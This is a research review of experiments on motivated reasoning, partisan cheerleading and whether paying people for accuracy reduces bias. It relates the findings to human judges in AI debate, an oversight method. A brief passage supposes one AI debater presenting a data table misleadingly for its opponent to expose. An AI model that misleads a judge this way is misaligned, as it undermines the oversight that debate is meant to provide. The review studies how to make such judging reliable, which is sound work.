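Dan Kahan and colleagues used this in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* (2017), one of the most influential experiments on political bias. They showed people a table of results and asked what it implied. In one version, the results came from a trial of a skin cream. In another, they concerned cities that had or hadn't banned carrying concealed handguns. A table of this kind, with invented numbers, could look like this:

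| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who used the cream | 200 | 100 |
| Patients who did not | 80 | 20 |

In the table, 80% of the patients without the cream got better, compared with 67% of those who used it, which suggests that the cream did harm. To see this, a reader has to compare the two rows as proportions. Many people stop before they do, when the cream still seems to work because 200 is the largest number in the table and twice as many users got better as got worse.

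For the handgun version, the researchers could keep the numbers and change the labels, so that "rash got better" became "crime fell". They could also swap the column headings, which reverses the correct answer. The tempting mistake then supports some people's politics and contradicts other people's.

Kahan and colleagues concluded that political motives interfered with people's reading of the data. They also claimed that people who were good with numbers were more biased than others, because they used their skill selectively to reach the answer that suited their side. If they are right, choosing more numerate judges could make political bias worse.

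A wider gap in accuracy between welcome and unwelcome answers can reflect greater skill rather than a stronger motive. Suppose everyone rechecks the tempting answer 70% of the time when they dislike it and 30% of the time when they like it, and rechecking leads to the right answer 90% of the time for people who are good with numbers and 30% of the time for people who are not. The numerate people will be right 63% of the time when the tempting answer is unwelcome and 27% of the time when it is welcome, a gap of 36 points. The others will be right 21% and 9% of the time, a gap of 12 points. Both groups are equally reluctant to recheck an answer they like, but the numerate group has a wider gap because its rechecks succeed more often. The numerate people would also be the better judges in both cases.

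The claim has had mixed support. Keller and colleagues describe an experiment by Washburn and Skitka (2018) in which liberals and conservatives both misread results from fictional scientific articles more often when they disliked the conclusion. This is evidence of the basic bias, but it doesn't show that skill makes it worse. In the syllogism study by Calvillo and colleagues, people who were more inclined to question their first answer reasoned better overall but were no more or less politically biased. A recent paper on how people judge political news cites a replication attempt by Persson and colleagues (2021) as another reason for caution about Kahan and colleagues' result.

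### Ability, difficulty and overconfidence

That paper, Cefala, Kartal and colleagues (2026), *Sorting fact from fiction when reasoning is motivated*, tested the effect of cognitive ability on a wider set of questions. The researchers gave broadly representative samples in Austria, Germany and the United Kingdom a news quiz on immigration, climate change, inequality, and a mixture of public health, science and conspiracy theories. They measured cognitive ability with a short reasoning test and people's education, and asked about each topic to find out who had a one-sided view.

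The researchers measured motivated reasoning as the difference between how often people were right when the correct answer suited their view and how often they were right when it didn't. More able people did better in both cases, but the difference didn't shrink as ability rose. It was also large enough that ability had a comparable effect on accuracy only when the researchers compared people who were very low on both measures of ability with people who were very high on both.

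On the science questions, in contrast to the average, people with more education showed more of the bias. They also tended to hold stronger views on this topic, which may explain the result. So the effect of ability may depend on whether able people are more committed to one side, which a test of a judge's numeracy or intelligence can't measure.

Cefala and colleagues also suggest that people are more biased on harder questions. Their mathematical model helps to explain why. In it, a correct answer is worth 1 to a person if it suits her view and 1 − v if it doesn't, where v is the strength of her directional motive, from 0 up to almost 1. A wrong answer is worth nothing. Suppose she would like a news item to be true and thinks that the probability of this is p. The expected value of answering "true" is p, and that of answering "false" is (1 − p)(1 − v). She does better by answering "true"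 whenever

p > (1 − v) / (2 − v).

Without a motive, v is 0 and she answers "true" if she thinks the item is more likely true than false. If v is 0.5, she answers "true" if she thinks the probability that it is true is above one third. On an easy question, she is nearly certain either way, so the lower threshold rarely matters. On a hard question, her estimate may well fall between a third and a half, where the motive changes her answer from "false" to "true". If this applies to debate, the problem is serious, because debate is for questions that judges find hard.

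The evidence for this pattern is weaker than the reasoning behind it. Some of it comes from comparing this quiz with easier ones in other studies, which also differed in their participants and methods. Under the model, misreporting also counts as motivated reasoning. For example, a woman who answers "true" to an item she gives a 40% chance of being true still thinks it is probably false.

The participants then retook the quiz with an informative but sometimes wrong report on each item. They seldom changed their answers, especially when the report contradicted an answer that suited their view. Overconfidence, measured as the difference between people's estimated and actual scores, also made some of them less willing to change. A debate judge who overrates her first impression might likewise resist a good rebuttal, even if she doesn't care which side wins.

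### Checking other people's arguments

In all of these experiments, people evaluated material that someone else had written, and they might do worse with their own. Hugo Mercier, a psychologist, argued in a 2016 review that people are biased and undemanding when they produce arguments but more careful when they evaluate other people's. He expects reasoning to work better when people disagree and debate, because they then spend more of their effort evaluating arguments.

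In experiments by Emmanuel Trouche, Mercier and colleagues, people solved reasoning problems and gave their reasons. The researchers later showed them some of their own reasons as if another participant had written them. Many people who didn't notice the trick rejected their own reasons, and did so more often when the reasons were bad. People evidently can find flaws in reasons but often don't look for them in their own, a difference the researchers call selective laziness.

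Debate fits this account well, because the judge only evaluates and each debater has a strong reason to attack the other's arguments. Little and Nunnari found that people showed a bias when they had to argue for a side but not when they only evaluated a policy, which also supports this account.

Still, people can be better at checking other people's arguments than their own and yet judge them unfairly. The participants who accepted invalid syllogisms and preferred appeals to authority for their own side were evaluating strangers' arguments. Selective laziness could also affect a debate if a judge reads an argument she had already thought of, because she may treat it as her own and accept it without much checking.

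### Is it belief, or a wish?

The syllogism experiments show belief bias, but they don't show that people's wishes caused it. Keller and colleagues' results for neutral arguments are a good reason to doubt that they did. Some of these arguments had a true conclusion, such as that all steel hammers are hard, and others had a false one, such as that all steel hammers are soft. People accepted 60% of the invalid arguments with true conclusions and 33% of those with false ones. Few people care how hard hammers are, yet this 27-point gap is larger than the political gaps for invalid arguments, which were 12 points among very liberal people and 19 among very conservative people.

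Ordinary belief bias could therefore account for the whole political effect. But people are surer about hammers than about immigration, so the smaller gap might instead come from a weaker belief combined with a wish for the conclusion to be true. Gampa and colleagues found that people's agreement with the particular conclusions mediated the political bias, but this doesn't separate belief from desire, because many of the conclusions were about what the law should be. A person who thinks that marijuana should be illegal usually also wants it to be illegal.

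Some participants may also have marked arguments whose conclusions favored their side as valid, to show support. Keller and colleagues doubt that people ignored the instructions, because the political arguments were mixed with neutral ones, on which people's politics made no difference.

The everyday-argument ratings have the same limitation. They show that belief affects how good an argument seems, and some of that effect may be reasonable. The table task and the news quiz come closer to testing a motive, since they compare answers that people would welcome with answers they wouldn't. But people usually expect the answers they would welcome. Someone who thinks gun bans reduce crime may recheck a table that suggests otherwise simply because it surprises her. Unlike Thaler's uninformative messages, neither design removes the influence of prior beliefs.

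*Reasoning about climate change* (2023) tried to separate the explanations by comparing people's quick judgements of arguments with their judgements after more thought. If people think in order to defend their political side, more thought should increase the bias. The study found no evidence favouring this explanation over its rivals. For climate-sceptical arguments, the results fitted a simpler account in which thinking makes people's judgements more consistent with what they already believe. For arguments on the other side, more thought had no significant effect, possibly because most people had heard them before.

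Asking people about their own reasons gives better evidence of a motive. For *People recognize and condone their own morally motivated reasoning*, Cusimano and Lombrozo (2023) surveyed 122 people and then another 225 about subjects such as God, free will and genetically modified food. People sometimes held a belief they considered morally good while saying they lacked evidence for it. In further experiments, the researchers gave people moral reasons to favour a conclusion, such as that the alternative would be disrespectful. People demanded more evidence for the conclusion they found morally worse, recognised that morality had influenced them, and approved of their reasoning.

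This differs from Kunda's account, in which people don't notice that a wish is guiding them. It also creates a different problem for debate. A judge who would be embarrassed by a bias may correct it when an opponent points it out, but pointing it out may have no effect on a judge who thinks a decent person ought to be biased on the question.

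## Does paying for correct answers reduce partisan errors about facts and news?

Someone who rejects an unwelcome claim may think it is false, or she may have answered carelessly or be unwilling to say what she knows. Researchers can test this by paying for correct answers. Offering a person a dollar for the right answer doesn't change what she already believes about unemployment, so if her answer changes, something besides her prior belief was affecting it.

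### What a payment could change

Suppose a pollster asks a man whether unemployment rose under a president he dislikes. He says it rose when he isn't paid for his answer, but says it fell when he can earn a dollar for being right.

A respondent who corrects his answer when offered a dollar may have known the correct answer all along and answered wrongly to make the president look bad. Political scientists call this partisan cheerleading, giving an answer that favours one's own party without believing it. If so, the dollar gets him to report what he believes without changing it.

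Another possibility is that he hadn't really thought about the question. He said "rose" because he associates that president with bad news, and the dollar made him stop and try to remember some figures.

Or he may have thought about it both times but weighed his memories differently. Without payment, he gave a lot of weight to a factory that closed in his town and very little to the new jobs at the hospital, because he wanted the president to have failed. With a dollar at stake, he treated the two more evenly. In that case, payment reduced his motivated reasoning.

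A debate judge would be thinking better if she paid more attention or weighed evidence more fairly. If she merely stopped cheerleading (giving answers she doesn't believe because they favor her side), her verdicts would improve even though her thinking hadn't, and training uses only the verdicts. But stopping cheerleading doesn't help a judge who sincerely reaches the wrong answer.

Payment can also lead people to answer insincerely. If the man thinks official statistics are rigged, he may give the official answer to earn the dollar while still believing that unemployment rose.

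### Paying people to admit ignorance

Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, used a simple model of cheerleading to design two experiments. In the model, a Democrat chooses between an answer that flatters her party and one that doesn't. She thinks the flattering answer has probability p of being correct. She gets a payment I if she is right, and some pleasure c from cheering for her party. She also values honesty, by an amount equal to the probability that her answer is true. The flattering answer is therefore worth (1 + I)p + c to her, and the other answer is worth (1 + I)(1 − p). She gives the flattering answer whenever

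c ≥ (1 + I)(1 − 2p).

If she thinks the flattering answer has a 30% chance of being right, she will give it if c is at least 0.4 without payment, or at least 0.8 with a payment of 1, so payment stops some people from cheering. But if she thinks the chance is 50%, the threshold for c is zero whatever the payment. Both answers are equally likely to earn her the money, so she may as well cheer. Some partisan differences could therefore survive payment even if Democrats and Republicans had exactly the same beliefs.

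Bullock and colleagues ran the first experiment in October 2008, on a sample chosen to resemble the American adult population. They analysed the answers of 419 Democrats and Republicans to questions on subjects such as casualties in Iraq and the economy under George W. Bush. People had 20 seconds for each question. About half of them earned an entry in a draw for a $200 gift certificate with each correct answer. The researchers valued this incentive at roughly 17 cents a question. On the eight questions where the parties clearly differed, the average gap between them was 11.8% of the answer scale without payment and 5.3% with it, a reduction of 55%.

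The second experiment, in 2012, recruited 795 Democrats and Republicans from Mechanical Turk. One group earned between 10 cents and $1 for each correct answer, and their partisan gap was 5.8% of the scale, 60% below the unpaid group's 14.5%. Another group was offered the same payments but could also answer "don't know" and receive a fifth, a quarter or a third of the payment for a correct answer. They chose "don't know" 48% of the time, and their gap was 2.8%, about 80% below the unpaid group's.

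Bullock and colleagues conclude that many people give partisan answers while knowing that they don't know the truth. There is good evidence of this ignorance. Participants answered by placing a marker that covered a fifth of the scale, and they were right if it overlapped the true figure, so a random guess would be right about a fifth of the time. When "don't know" paid only a fifth as much as a correct answer, 46% of responses were still "don't know". Participants who chose it apparently thought they could do little better than chance, unless they preferred a small certain payment to a gamble.

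The evidence that respondents had been cheerleading is weaker. The researchers placed every "don't know" at the same point on the scale for both parties, so each one automatically narrowed the gap between them. If a random 48% of the answers had become "don't know", the gap would have fallen from 5.8% to about 3.0%, which is almost exactly what happened. So the remaining answers were about as partisan as before. Someone with a slight but sincere leaning towards her party's answer might also have chosen "don't know" for the certain payment.

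Another result from the first experiment fits cheerleading better. Without payment, people whose answers favoured Democrats by one standard deviation more were 22 percentage points more likely to plan to vote for Barack Obama. With payment, the difference was 13 points. Some unpaid answers may have expressed support for a candidate more than a belief about the facts. But participants received no evidence to evaluate, so neither experiment can show whether payment helps people check data or reasoning.

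### True news from the other side

Steve Rathje, Sander van der Linden and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of paying for correct answers about news headlines in four experiments with 3,364 Americans. Each participant saw 16 headlines, laid out like Facebook posts, half of which were true. In an earlier test, Democrats had found half of the headlines more believable than Republicans did, and Republicans had found the other half more believable than Democrats did. One true headline that appealed to Democrats reported that Facebook had removed Trump advertisements containing a symbol the Nazis once used.

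Participants rated how accurate each headline was. Those in the paid group earned $1 for getting at least 15 right and 50 cents for 13 or 14. The researchers measured partisan bias as the number of headlines favourable to a participant's party that the participant rated as true, minus the number of unfavourable ones rated as true. In the first experiment, with 462 people, the difference was 1.91 headlines without payment and 1.31 with it, a fall of 31%. Accuracy improved less, from 10.4 correct answers to 11.0.

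Most of the change came from true headlines that favoured the other party. Unpaid participants rated 38% of them as true, and paid participants 52%. In the combined data from all four experiments, payment increased belief in each of the eight true headlines but didn't significantly reduce belief in any of the false ones.

Payment made people more willing to accept true news that favored the other side, but it did not make them more suspicious of false news that favored their own. The lack of effect on false news matters for debate, because a judge may need to notice when the side she prefers is saying something false. It also means cheerleading is unlikely to be the main reason people endorsed those false headlines, since payment should have made them say the headlines were false if they had known.

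The second experiment, with 998 people, also tried paying participants to please their own side. Some could earn up to $1 by predicting which headlines members of their party would like. They made each prediction just before rating that headline's accuracy. Others could earn money for both the predictions and the accuracy ratings.

| What participants were paid for | Average correct answers out of 16 |
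|---|---|
| Neither task | 10.0 |
| Accuracy | 11.0 |
| Predicting what their party would like | 9.8 |
| Both | 10.4 |

The prediction task, which made people think about their party's reaction, removed more than half of the benefit of being paid for accuracy. The difference between 9.8 and 10.0 could easily be chance, but the two groups that did the task were significantly less accurate than the two that didn't. The task had no detectable effect on partisan bias, so it apparently made people worse at telling true from false in general, perhaps by distracting them. It also made them more willing to share news that favoured their party, whether or not the news was true.

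### Did the payment change what people believed?

Participants in these experiments knew that the correct answers came from fact-checkers. A Republican could earn the money by guessing what a fact-checker would think, without changing her own view. One referee raised this objection in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information* for the study. When the researchers asked participants directly, only 5% admitted to giving answers they didn't believe. The referee replied that if one person in 20 will admit to this, others have probably done it without admitting it. The referee also compared the result to surveys in which far more Americans accept evolution when asked what is true "according to scientists".

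Conservatives responded more strongly to payment than liberals did. Their average rose from 9.3 correct answers to 10.1, while unpaid liberals averaged 10.9. The referee took the stronger response as a sign that conservatives already knew some of their usual answers were wrong. Rathje and colleagues instead conclude that part of conservatives' lower accuracy comes from a lack of motivation to be accurate. The numbers fit both explanations, since a person who knows the answer but doesn't give it also lacks motivation to be accurate.

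A fourth experiment, added after the referees first read the paper, tested an unpaid prompt on 983 participants, partly to answer this objection. Some participants read that most people value accuracy and that sharing false information harms a person's reputation. They were asked to be as accurate as possible and told that they would learn how well they had done. They rated 44% of the other party's true headlines as true, compared with 35% in the group with no prompt or payment and 49% in the paid group.

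The prompt offered no money, so a desire to be paid for matching the fact-checkers can't explain its effect. But people who expect a score may still try to give the answer that will be marked correct. The prompt had no significant effect on partisan bias or overall accuracy, although the experiment was too small to detect modest effects. Participants in the paid groups took slightly longer over each headline, which suggests that some thought more carefully. So payment probably improved some people's thinking, but the experiments can't show how much of the 30% reduction in bias came from better thinking and how much from more careful reporting.

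The better-known studies of unpaid accuracy prompts measure what people share. Martel, Rathje and colleagues, in *On the Efficacy of Accuracy Prompts Across Partisan Lines*, combined 21 sets of results covering 27,828 participants. The team included researchers who disagreed about whether prompts work on conservatives. In all 70 of their statistical models, prompts improved the quality of the news people chose to share. But people sometimes share things they don't believe, so a prompt may improve what they share by reminding them to think about accuracy, without changing their beliefs.

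### Forecasts that nobody could look up

People can't recite the official answer to a forecasting question because it doesn't exist yet. In the week before the first round of Argentina's 2023 presidential election, Marino Fages (2024), in *Motivated Forecasts*, asked 1,162 students and alumni of an Argentine university to forecast inflation, unemployment, and the official and black-market prices of the US dollar under each of the three main candidates. Lower numbers were better news on all of these measures.

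All participants had a chance to win one of thirty $100 prizes. Half could earn extra chances by accurately forecasting the economy, and the other half by accurately forecasting things like football results and the price of bitcoin. Both groups had some reason to take the survey seriously, but only the first had a reason to be careful about the economy.

Without the economic incentive, the gap between a person's highest and lowest forecasts for the black-market dollar averaged 618 pesos. The incentive reduced it by 170 pesos, or 28%. The gaps for inflation and unemployment shrank much less, and most of those reductions could be due to chance.

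The 28% figure may overstate the change in partisanship, because the measure ignores which candidate a person supports and would also shrink if people made less extreme forecasts. Marino Fages compared forecasts for each person's least and most favoured candidates, a measure he had not registered in advance. By that measure, the gap in black-market dollar forecasts fell by about 23%.

The change came mainly from less pessimistic forecasts about candidates whom people opposed. This resembles the headline results, where people gave more credit to the other side but did not become harder on their own. Participants with the economic incentive also took 31 seconds longer on average. They couldn't have used that time to look up the right forecasts, so some of them were probably thinking harder. But the result also fits cheerleading, because paid and unpaid participants may have had the same expectations,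 with the unpaid ones exaggerating how badly candidates they disliked would do.

The payment was also a weaker incentive than it appears, because a forecast about a candidate's presidency can't prove accurate if the candidate loses. Participants therefore had the least reason to be careful about candidates they expected to lose.

Marino Fages told half of the participants the correct current figures before they made their forecasts, but this did not narrow the partisan gaps overall. Many participants already knew the price of the dollar, so partisan differences in those forecasts probably didn't come from not knowing the current price. Participants knew least about unemployment. For unemployment forecasts, payment narrowed the gap by 4.9 percentage points among people who had not seen the current figures but seemed to widen it by 3.4 points among those who had, though the evidence for the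 widening is weak.

### How well do these results hold up?

Matthew Graham (2026) reanalysed 44 American studies that had tried to make people's answers to political questions less partisan. Some paid for correct answers, and others used methods such as asking people to be honest. On average, the methods reduced partisan bias by about a quarter, according to Poliscidata's *Partisan 'Cheerleading' Accounts For About a Quarter of Survey Bias*, a summary of the paper. Payment reduced it by about a third. The reductions of 55% and 60% that Bullock and colleagues found are therefore unusually large, while the 30% for headlines is typical.

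The summary's title overstates how much is known about the cause. Graham found that payment could work by stopping people from misreporting their beliefs or by making them reason more fairly, and that most experiments can't show which. Under either explanation, the effects should be larger among strong partisans and educated people, but he found no good evidence that they are. Larger payments didn't clearly work better than small ones. Three experiments compared payment with a simple request for honesty or accuracy, and payment was clearly better in only one, Rathje and colleagues' fourth experiment.

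Some people do misreport their beliefs. Schaffner and Luks showed Americans photographs of the crowds at the inaugurations of Obama and Donald Trump and asked which crowd was larger. About 15% of Republicans chose Trump's, which was obviously smaller, compared with 4% of Democrats. Few of those Republicans can have believed their answer. But most political questions can't be settled by looking at a photograph. An earlier review, *Partisan Bias in Surveys*, concluded that partisan answers are often not sincere, considered beliefs, but that their causes are hard to determine.

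Graham tried to separate the explanations in a new experiment with over 2,800 American adults in April and May 2025. He told PsyPost that "we don't really understand why" surveys exaggerate partisan bias. According to the outlet's headline, exaggerated answers were not to blame for partisan views of the economy after Trump's election win. Cheerleading may therefore be common on some questions and rare on others. In the reanalysis, the evidence that people exaggerate was among the weakest for COVID-19, a subject that researchers have used to test AI debate. If judges sincerely hold their partisan views about COVID-19, paying them to report honestly won't help much. But the studies differed in method as well as subject, so the comparison between subjects is only suggestive.

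A smaller partisan gap also doesn't guarantee better judgement. *Less Partisan but No More Competent* reports an experiment without payment for accuracy in which people classified political statements as facts or opinions. Letting some of them first say whether they agreed with each statement made their classifications less partisan but not significantly more accurate. The paper's proposed explanation is that partisanship had been producing both right and wrong answers, so reducing it removed some of each.

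The benefit of payment may also depend on what people already know. *Partisan belief in new misinformation is resistant to accuracy incentives* (2024) tested claims that most people wouldn't have encountered. In its first experiment, 350 participants read tweet-length summaries of 20 politically charged research findings, half of which had been reversed. They decided which to share as true and which to discard, and half of the participants earned 10 cents for each correct decision. The study concluded that incentives did little to change partisan belief in such claims. This fits the cheerleading model, in which payment works only on people who know or suspect that their party's answer is wrong.

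Studies disagree on how much payment helps. *How different incentives reduce scientific misinformation online* compared several incentives for judging science news accurately, and money had the largest effect. But in *The motivation and consequence of fact-checking behavior* (2025), a bonus for correct judgements raised accuracy by only 0.6%, which was not statistically significant. Participants started at 56% accuracy, barely better than guessing. Access to fact-checks raised accuracy by 18.5%, and adding the bonus to the fact-checks made no significant difference. These participants seem to have lacked information more than motivation, and the same may be true of a judge who knows little about the subject of a debate.

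## Does payment also improve the way people check data and arguments?

A person answering a question about unemployment may already know the answer, and a dollar can be enough to make her recall or admit it. A debate judge usually sees a table or an argument for the first time and has to work out whether it supports the debater's claim. To find out whether payment would help judges, researchers need to pay people for correctly interpreting unfamiliar evidence.

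### A dollar for reading a table

Chung, Govindan and Pechenkina (2022), in *The effect of incentives on motivated numeracy amidst COVID-19*, tested this with a version of Kahan and colleagues' gun-control table. In May 2021, when mask mandates were dividing American politicians, they showed 3,050 adults an invented table about COVID-19. One row covered cities with a mask mandate, and the other covered cities without one. The columns gave the number of cities where cases had risen and the number where they had fallen. As in the original, swapping the column headings reversed the correct answer. The researchers expected conservatives to welcome a table in which mandates went with rising cases, and liberals to welcome the opposite.

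Two-thirds of the participants were told before seeing the table that a correct answer would earn them $1. The others were told that their answer wouldn't affect their pay. Everyone also took a six-question test of numeracy, or skill with numbers.

The dollar made no detectable difference to accuracy. About 42% of unpaid participants chose the right answer, and the estimated effect of payment was −0.1 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.9, which rules out a gain of more than about 4 points. According to the study's *Online Appendix*, the researchers chose their sample size assuming that payment would raise accuracy by 30%, from 42% to about 55%. That assumption was probably too optimistic. They based it partly on a 55% gain in accuracy that they attributed to Bullock and colleagues, but that figure seems to be the reduction in the gap between the parties.

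The results for bias are much less precise. The researchers used a statistical model to predict how often different people would read the table correctly. In these predictions, "less numerate" means about one right answer out of six on the numeracy test, and "more numerate" means more than four.

| Participants | Correct on an unwelcome table | Correct on a welcome table | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
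| Less numerate, unpaid | 41% | 45% | 4 |
| Less numerate, paid | 40% | 39% | −1 |
| More numerate, unpaid | 34% | 49% | 15 |
| More numerate, paid | 40% | 49% | 9 |

Payment narrowed the gap by 5 or 6 points in both groups. This could be chance, but the data are also compatible with payment having eliminated the bias of a person with average numeracy. So the experiment is good evidence that a dollar doesn't make people much more accurate, but it is too imprecise to show whether a dollar makes them less biased.

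When paid, the more numerate people became better at reading unwelcome tables, as one would want from a judge, but the less numerate became worse at reading welcome ones. If the second result is real, payment made the less numerate people more even-handed but no more useful as judges.

More numerate people also showed more bias than less numerate people, as Kahan and colleagues had claimed. The difference was 12 points without payment (p = 0.073) and 10 points with it (p = 0.023). The planned test used only unpaid participants, so Chung and colleagues don't count this as a confirmation.

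An accuracy of 42% is worse than the 50% expected from guessing. Tables of this kind have a tempting wrong answer, but the question may also have misled people. The two answer options in the appendix were that cities with a mandate "saw an INCREASE" in cases or "saw a DECREASE", and neither mentioned the cities without a mandate, so a careful reader could have thought that only the first row mattered. A dollar wouldn't have helped someone who misunderstood the question this way, because she would have felt no need to look again.

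Payment might have a larger effect in other settings. The instructions told both paid and unpaid participants to calculate the answer, which already encouraged the unpaid group to make an effort. The survey company also removed people who rushed, and the researchers removed those who couldn't say what the question had been about. The people removed may have been those whose answers would have improved most with more attention.

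The order of the tasks also mattered. Unpaid participants showed a bias only when the table came before the numeracy test. Taking the test first may have got people into the habit of calculating, or the chance to earn a dollar on it may have already made them careful. Among more numerate people who took the test first, payment for the table seemed to increase the bias. In an unplanned comparison, payment reduced the bias of conservatives by 24 to 30 points and increased that of more numerate liberals by 15. Because these effects are large and in opposite directions, they should be replicated before anyone bases a theory on them.

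### Ten cents after the table has gone

Participants knew about the dollar before they saw the mask table, so the money could have affected how carefully they read it. Khanna and Sood (2017), in *Motivated Responding in Studies of Factual Learning*, deliberately waited until they had shown people the gun-control table and taken it away before offering some of them an extra 10 cents for saying correctly what it showed.

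The delay helps to separate three ways a preference can distort how someone handles evidence. Suppose a man who opposes gun control sees data that favour a ban on concealed handguns. He might misread the data and sincerely conclude that they count against the ban, which Khanna and Sood call motivated learning. He might read them correctly but still answer that they count against the ban, which they call motivated responding. Or he might report the result correctly and then dismiss the study as badly done.

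In one version of the table, the city counts implied that crime had fallen in 25% of cities with a ban and 16% of those without one, which favours the ban.

The first two experiments included 1,290 people who had passed a numeracy test and had a view on the ban. Without the 10 cents, people who opposed the ban were right 55% of the time when the result was welcome and 43% when it was unwelcome. For people who wanted the ban, the figures were 56% and 41%.

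The offer had no effect on opponents of the ban, whose gap was 14 points with it and 12 without. Among people who wanted the ban, the gap disappeared because their accuracy on unwelcome tables rose from 41% to 57%. Some of them had apparently understood the unwelcome result and preferred not to report it. Others may have reconsidered the numbers from memory after the table was taken away. The 10 cents may therefore have improved some people's reasoning as well as their honesty.

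The evidence is too weak to conclude that one side of the gun debate misreads data while the other misreports it. The payment effects in the two groups differ by about 20 points, with a margin of error of about 23. When the groups are combined, with more weight on the more precise estimate, the estimate is that payment reduced the gap by about 5 points, with a margin of error of about 11. That is close to the result for the mask table, and similarly uncertain.

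Khanna and Sood then ran a third experiment with a more representative sample, using only unwelcome versions of the gun table. Payment again made no difference for opponents of the ban, who answered correctly about a third of the time with or without it. Accuracy among supporters rose from 26% to 33% with payment, though the evidence for this increase was weak.

An easier table about the minimum wage gave percentages instead of numbers of cities. Among people who opposed a higher minimum wage, payment reduced the gap from 27 points to 16, but this reduction could also be due to chance. People who supported a higher minimum wage were more accurate when the result was unwelcome (87%) than when it was welcome (76%). Motivated reasoning would produce the opposite pattern. Some of them may have assumed the rows were in the same order as in the gun table, which they had just seen.

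Participants also rated how convincing and well done the gun study was, on a scale from 0 to 10. Those offered 10 cents rated it 0.42 points higher when its result was welcome, compared with 0.08 points among the others. Khanna and Sood conclude that reducing bias in one judgment can increase it in another, because people who have to admit an unwelcome result then judge the study more harshly. This is plausible, but the difference between 0.42 and 0.08 is small enough to be due to chance. Among paid participants who reported the result correctly, ratings were over a point higher when the result was welcome, but people who get the answer right may differ from the rest in other ways.

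Payment had its clearest effect on one of the three kinds of bias, changing what some people reported. It didn't affect how well they remembered the numbers, and the experiment wasn't designed to change how they first read the table.

A debate judge could make all three mistakes before reaching a verdict. If she were paid only for reading a debater's table correctly, she could admit that the table favours one side, call the study unconvincing, and decide for the other side. Paying her for a correct verdict would give her a reason to be careful at every step.

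### A month's income for the right answer

Ten cents or a dollar may be too little. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues, in *Cognitive Biases*, tested much larger payments on 1,236 students in Nairobi. Students first answered two questions without a bonus, then two of a different kind with a chance to earn a bonus of either 130 Kenyan shillings (about $1.30) or 13,000 (about $130). The larger bonus was slightly more than a typical participant's monthly income.

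None of the questions concerned politics, and the students' only reason to prefer one answer over another was to be right. The experiment therefore tests whether strong motivation corrects ordinary reasoning errors, which can also lead a judge to the wrong verdict.

One question described a screening test for breast cancer. Of women aged 40, 1% have the disease, and the test is positive for 80% of them. It is also positive for 9.6% of women who don't have it. To find the probability that a woman with a positive result has cancer, one divides the true positives by all the positives:

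(0.01 × 0.8) / (0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.096) ≈ 7.8%.

Most people answer with a much higher number because they give too little weight to how rare the disease is. On questions like this, about 11% of students came close to the right answer with the small bonus and about 8% with the large one.

The closest task to checking an argument's logic was the Wason selection task, a standard puzzle in psychology. A student sees four cards, each with a number on one side and a colour on the other. The visible sides show 3, 8, green and brown. The student must turn over only the cards needed to test the claim that every card with an even number is green on the back. The right choices are 8 and brown, because the claim is false if the 8 isn't green on the back or if the brown card has an even number. People often turn over the green card, which can't disprove the claim.

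The share of students who chose the right cards was 19% with the small bonus and 14% with a bonus 100 times larger. The data rule out an improvement of more than about 3 percentage points.

Enke and colleagues also set the same problem in a bar, where students had to check whether anyone under 18 was drinking alcohol. The correct answer was to check the person drinking beer and the 16-year-old. This familiar setting helped far more than the offer of a month's income did. Across all levels of payment, 57% got the bar version right, compared with 14% for the cards.

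The large bonus did help with short puzzles that have an obvious but wrong answer, raising accuracy from 38% to about 48%. In one puzzle, a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, the bat costs 100 more than the ball, and the student has to find the price of the ball. The correct answer is 5, but many people say 10, which would make the bat 110 and the total 120.

Students tried harder on all the tasks when the bonus was large, spending 39% longer on those questions than on questions with the small bonus. But an extra minute was associated with only about a one percentage point higher chance of being right. Students' average confidence on the card and bar tasks was 6.2 out of 7, and a student who is nearly certain has little reason to look for another approach, however much money is at stake. The 68 researchers and students who predicted the results expected larger improvements than the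 experiment found.

### Effort needs a method

Enke and colleagues suggest that many of these problems depend more on finding the right approach than on effort. Someone who doubts that the ball costs 10 shillings can add up the prices and see the mistake. But in the card problem, a person can doubt her choice, stare at the cards for five minutes and still not realise that she should be looking for one that could break the rule.

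In the earlier example of people rechecking a tempting answer, rechecks succeeded 90% of the time for numerate people and 30% of the time for others. If payment makes both groups recheck 70% of the time instead of 40%, accuracy rises from 36% to 63% for numerate people but only from 12% to 21% for the others. Paying someone who has no idea how to solve the problem doesn't improve their accuracy, because their rechecks never succeed.

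This could be why payment has helped more with factual questions. A person who knows that unemployment fell only has to recall it and say so. To interpret a new table, she also needs to know to compare the rows as proportions. The mask experiment fits this account loosely. On tables whose results were neither welcome nor unwelcome, payment raised the predicted accuracy of more numerate people from 41% to 45% and lowered that of less numerate people from 43% to 40%. The evidence for this difference is weak, and the gain is much smaller than in the made-up example.

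A debate opponent might supply the missing method. If one AI system presents the gun table misleadingly, the other can tell the judge to compare 25% with 16%. Payment might then help a debate judge more than it helps someone reading the table alone. This is a guess, because none of the experiments in this section included an opponent or asked people to judge a written argument.

Knowing how to check data doesn't guarantee fairness either. In Khanna and Sood's first two experiments, the opponents of the handgun ban had passed a numeracy test and could earn money for being right, but they still did 14 points better when they welcomed the result. Thaler's task needed no calculation, and participants still showed a political bias despite a bonus for accuracy. A skilled judge may therefore remain somewhat biased even when she is paid to be accurate.

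### Paying for the check instead of the answer

If people need a method, one option is to teach them one and pay them to use it. A practical advantage in debate is that the person running it can see whether a judge opened a source or redid a calculation, even when nobody yet knows which answer is right.

In *Closing the Motivation Gap*, Qian, Shen and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of payment in an experiment on misleading pictures. Their 1,419 American participants rated the accuracy of four news posts on an imitation of Facebook. All the photographs were real, but half had captions describing something unrelated. Most participants first learned to do a reverse image search, which finds other places where a picture has appeared online and can reveal where it came from.

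Some participants earned $1 for each picture they searched for, even if they rated the post incorrectly, while others earned $1 for each correct rating, whether or not they had searched. Two more groups received a badge on their profile instead of money, and another learned the method but received no reward. A week later, 1,147 people came back and rated the same four posts and two new ones, without rewards.

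Each score below is people's average credibility rating for accurate posts minus their average rating for misleading ones. Zero means they couldn't tell the two apart, and the highest possible score is 4.

| Reward in the first session | First session | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| $1 for each search | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Badge for each search | 0.07 | 0.54 |
| $1 for each correct rating | 0.02 | 0.93 |
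| Badge for each correct rating | −0.21 | 0.94 |
| No reward | −0.04 | 0.68 |

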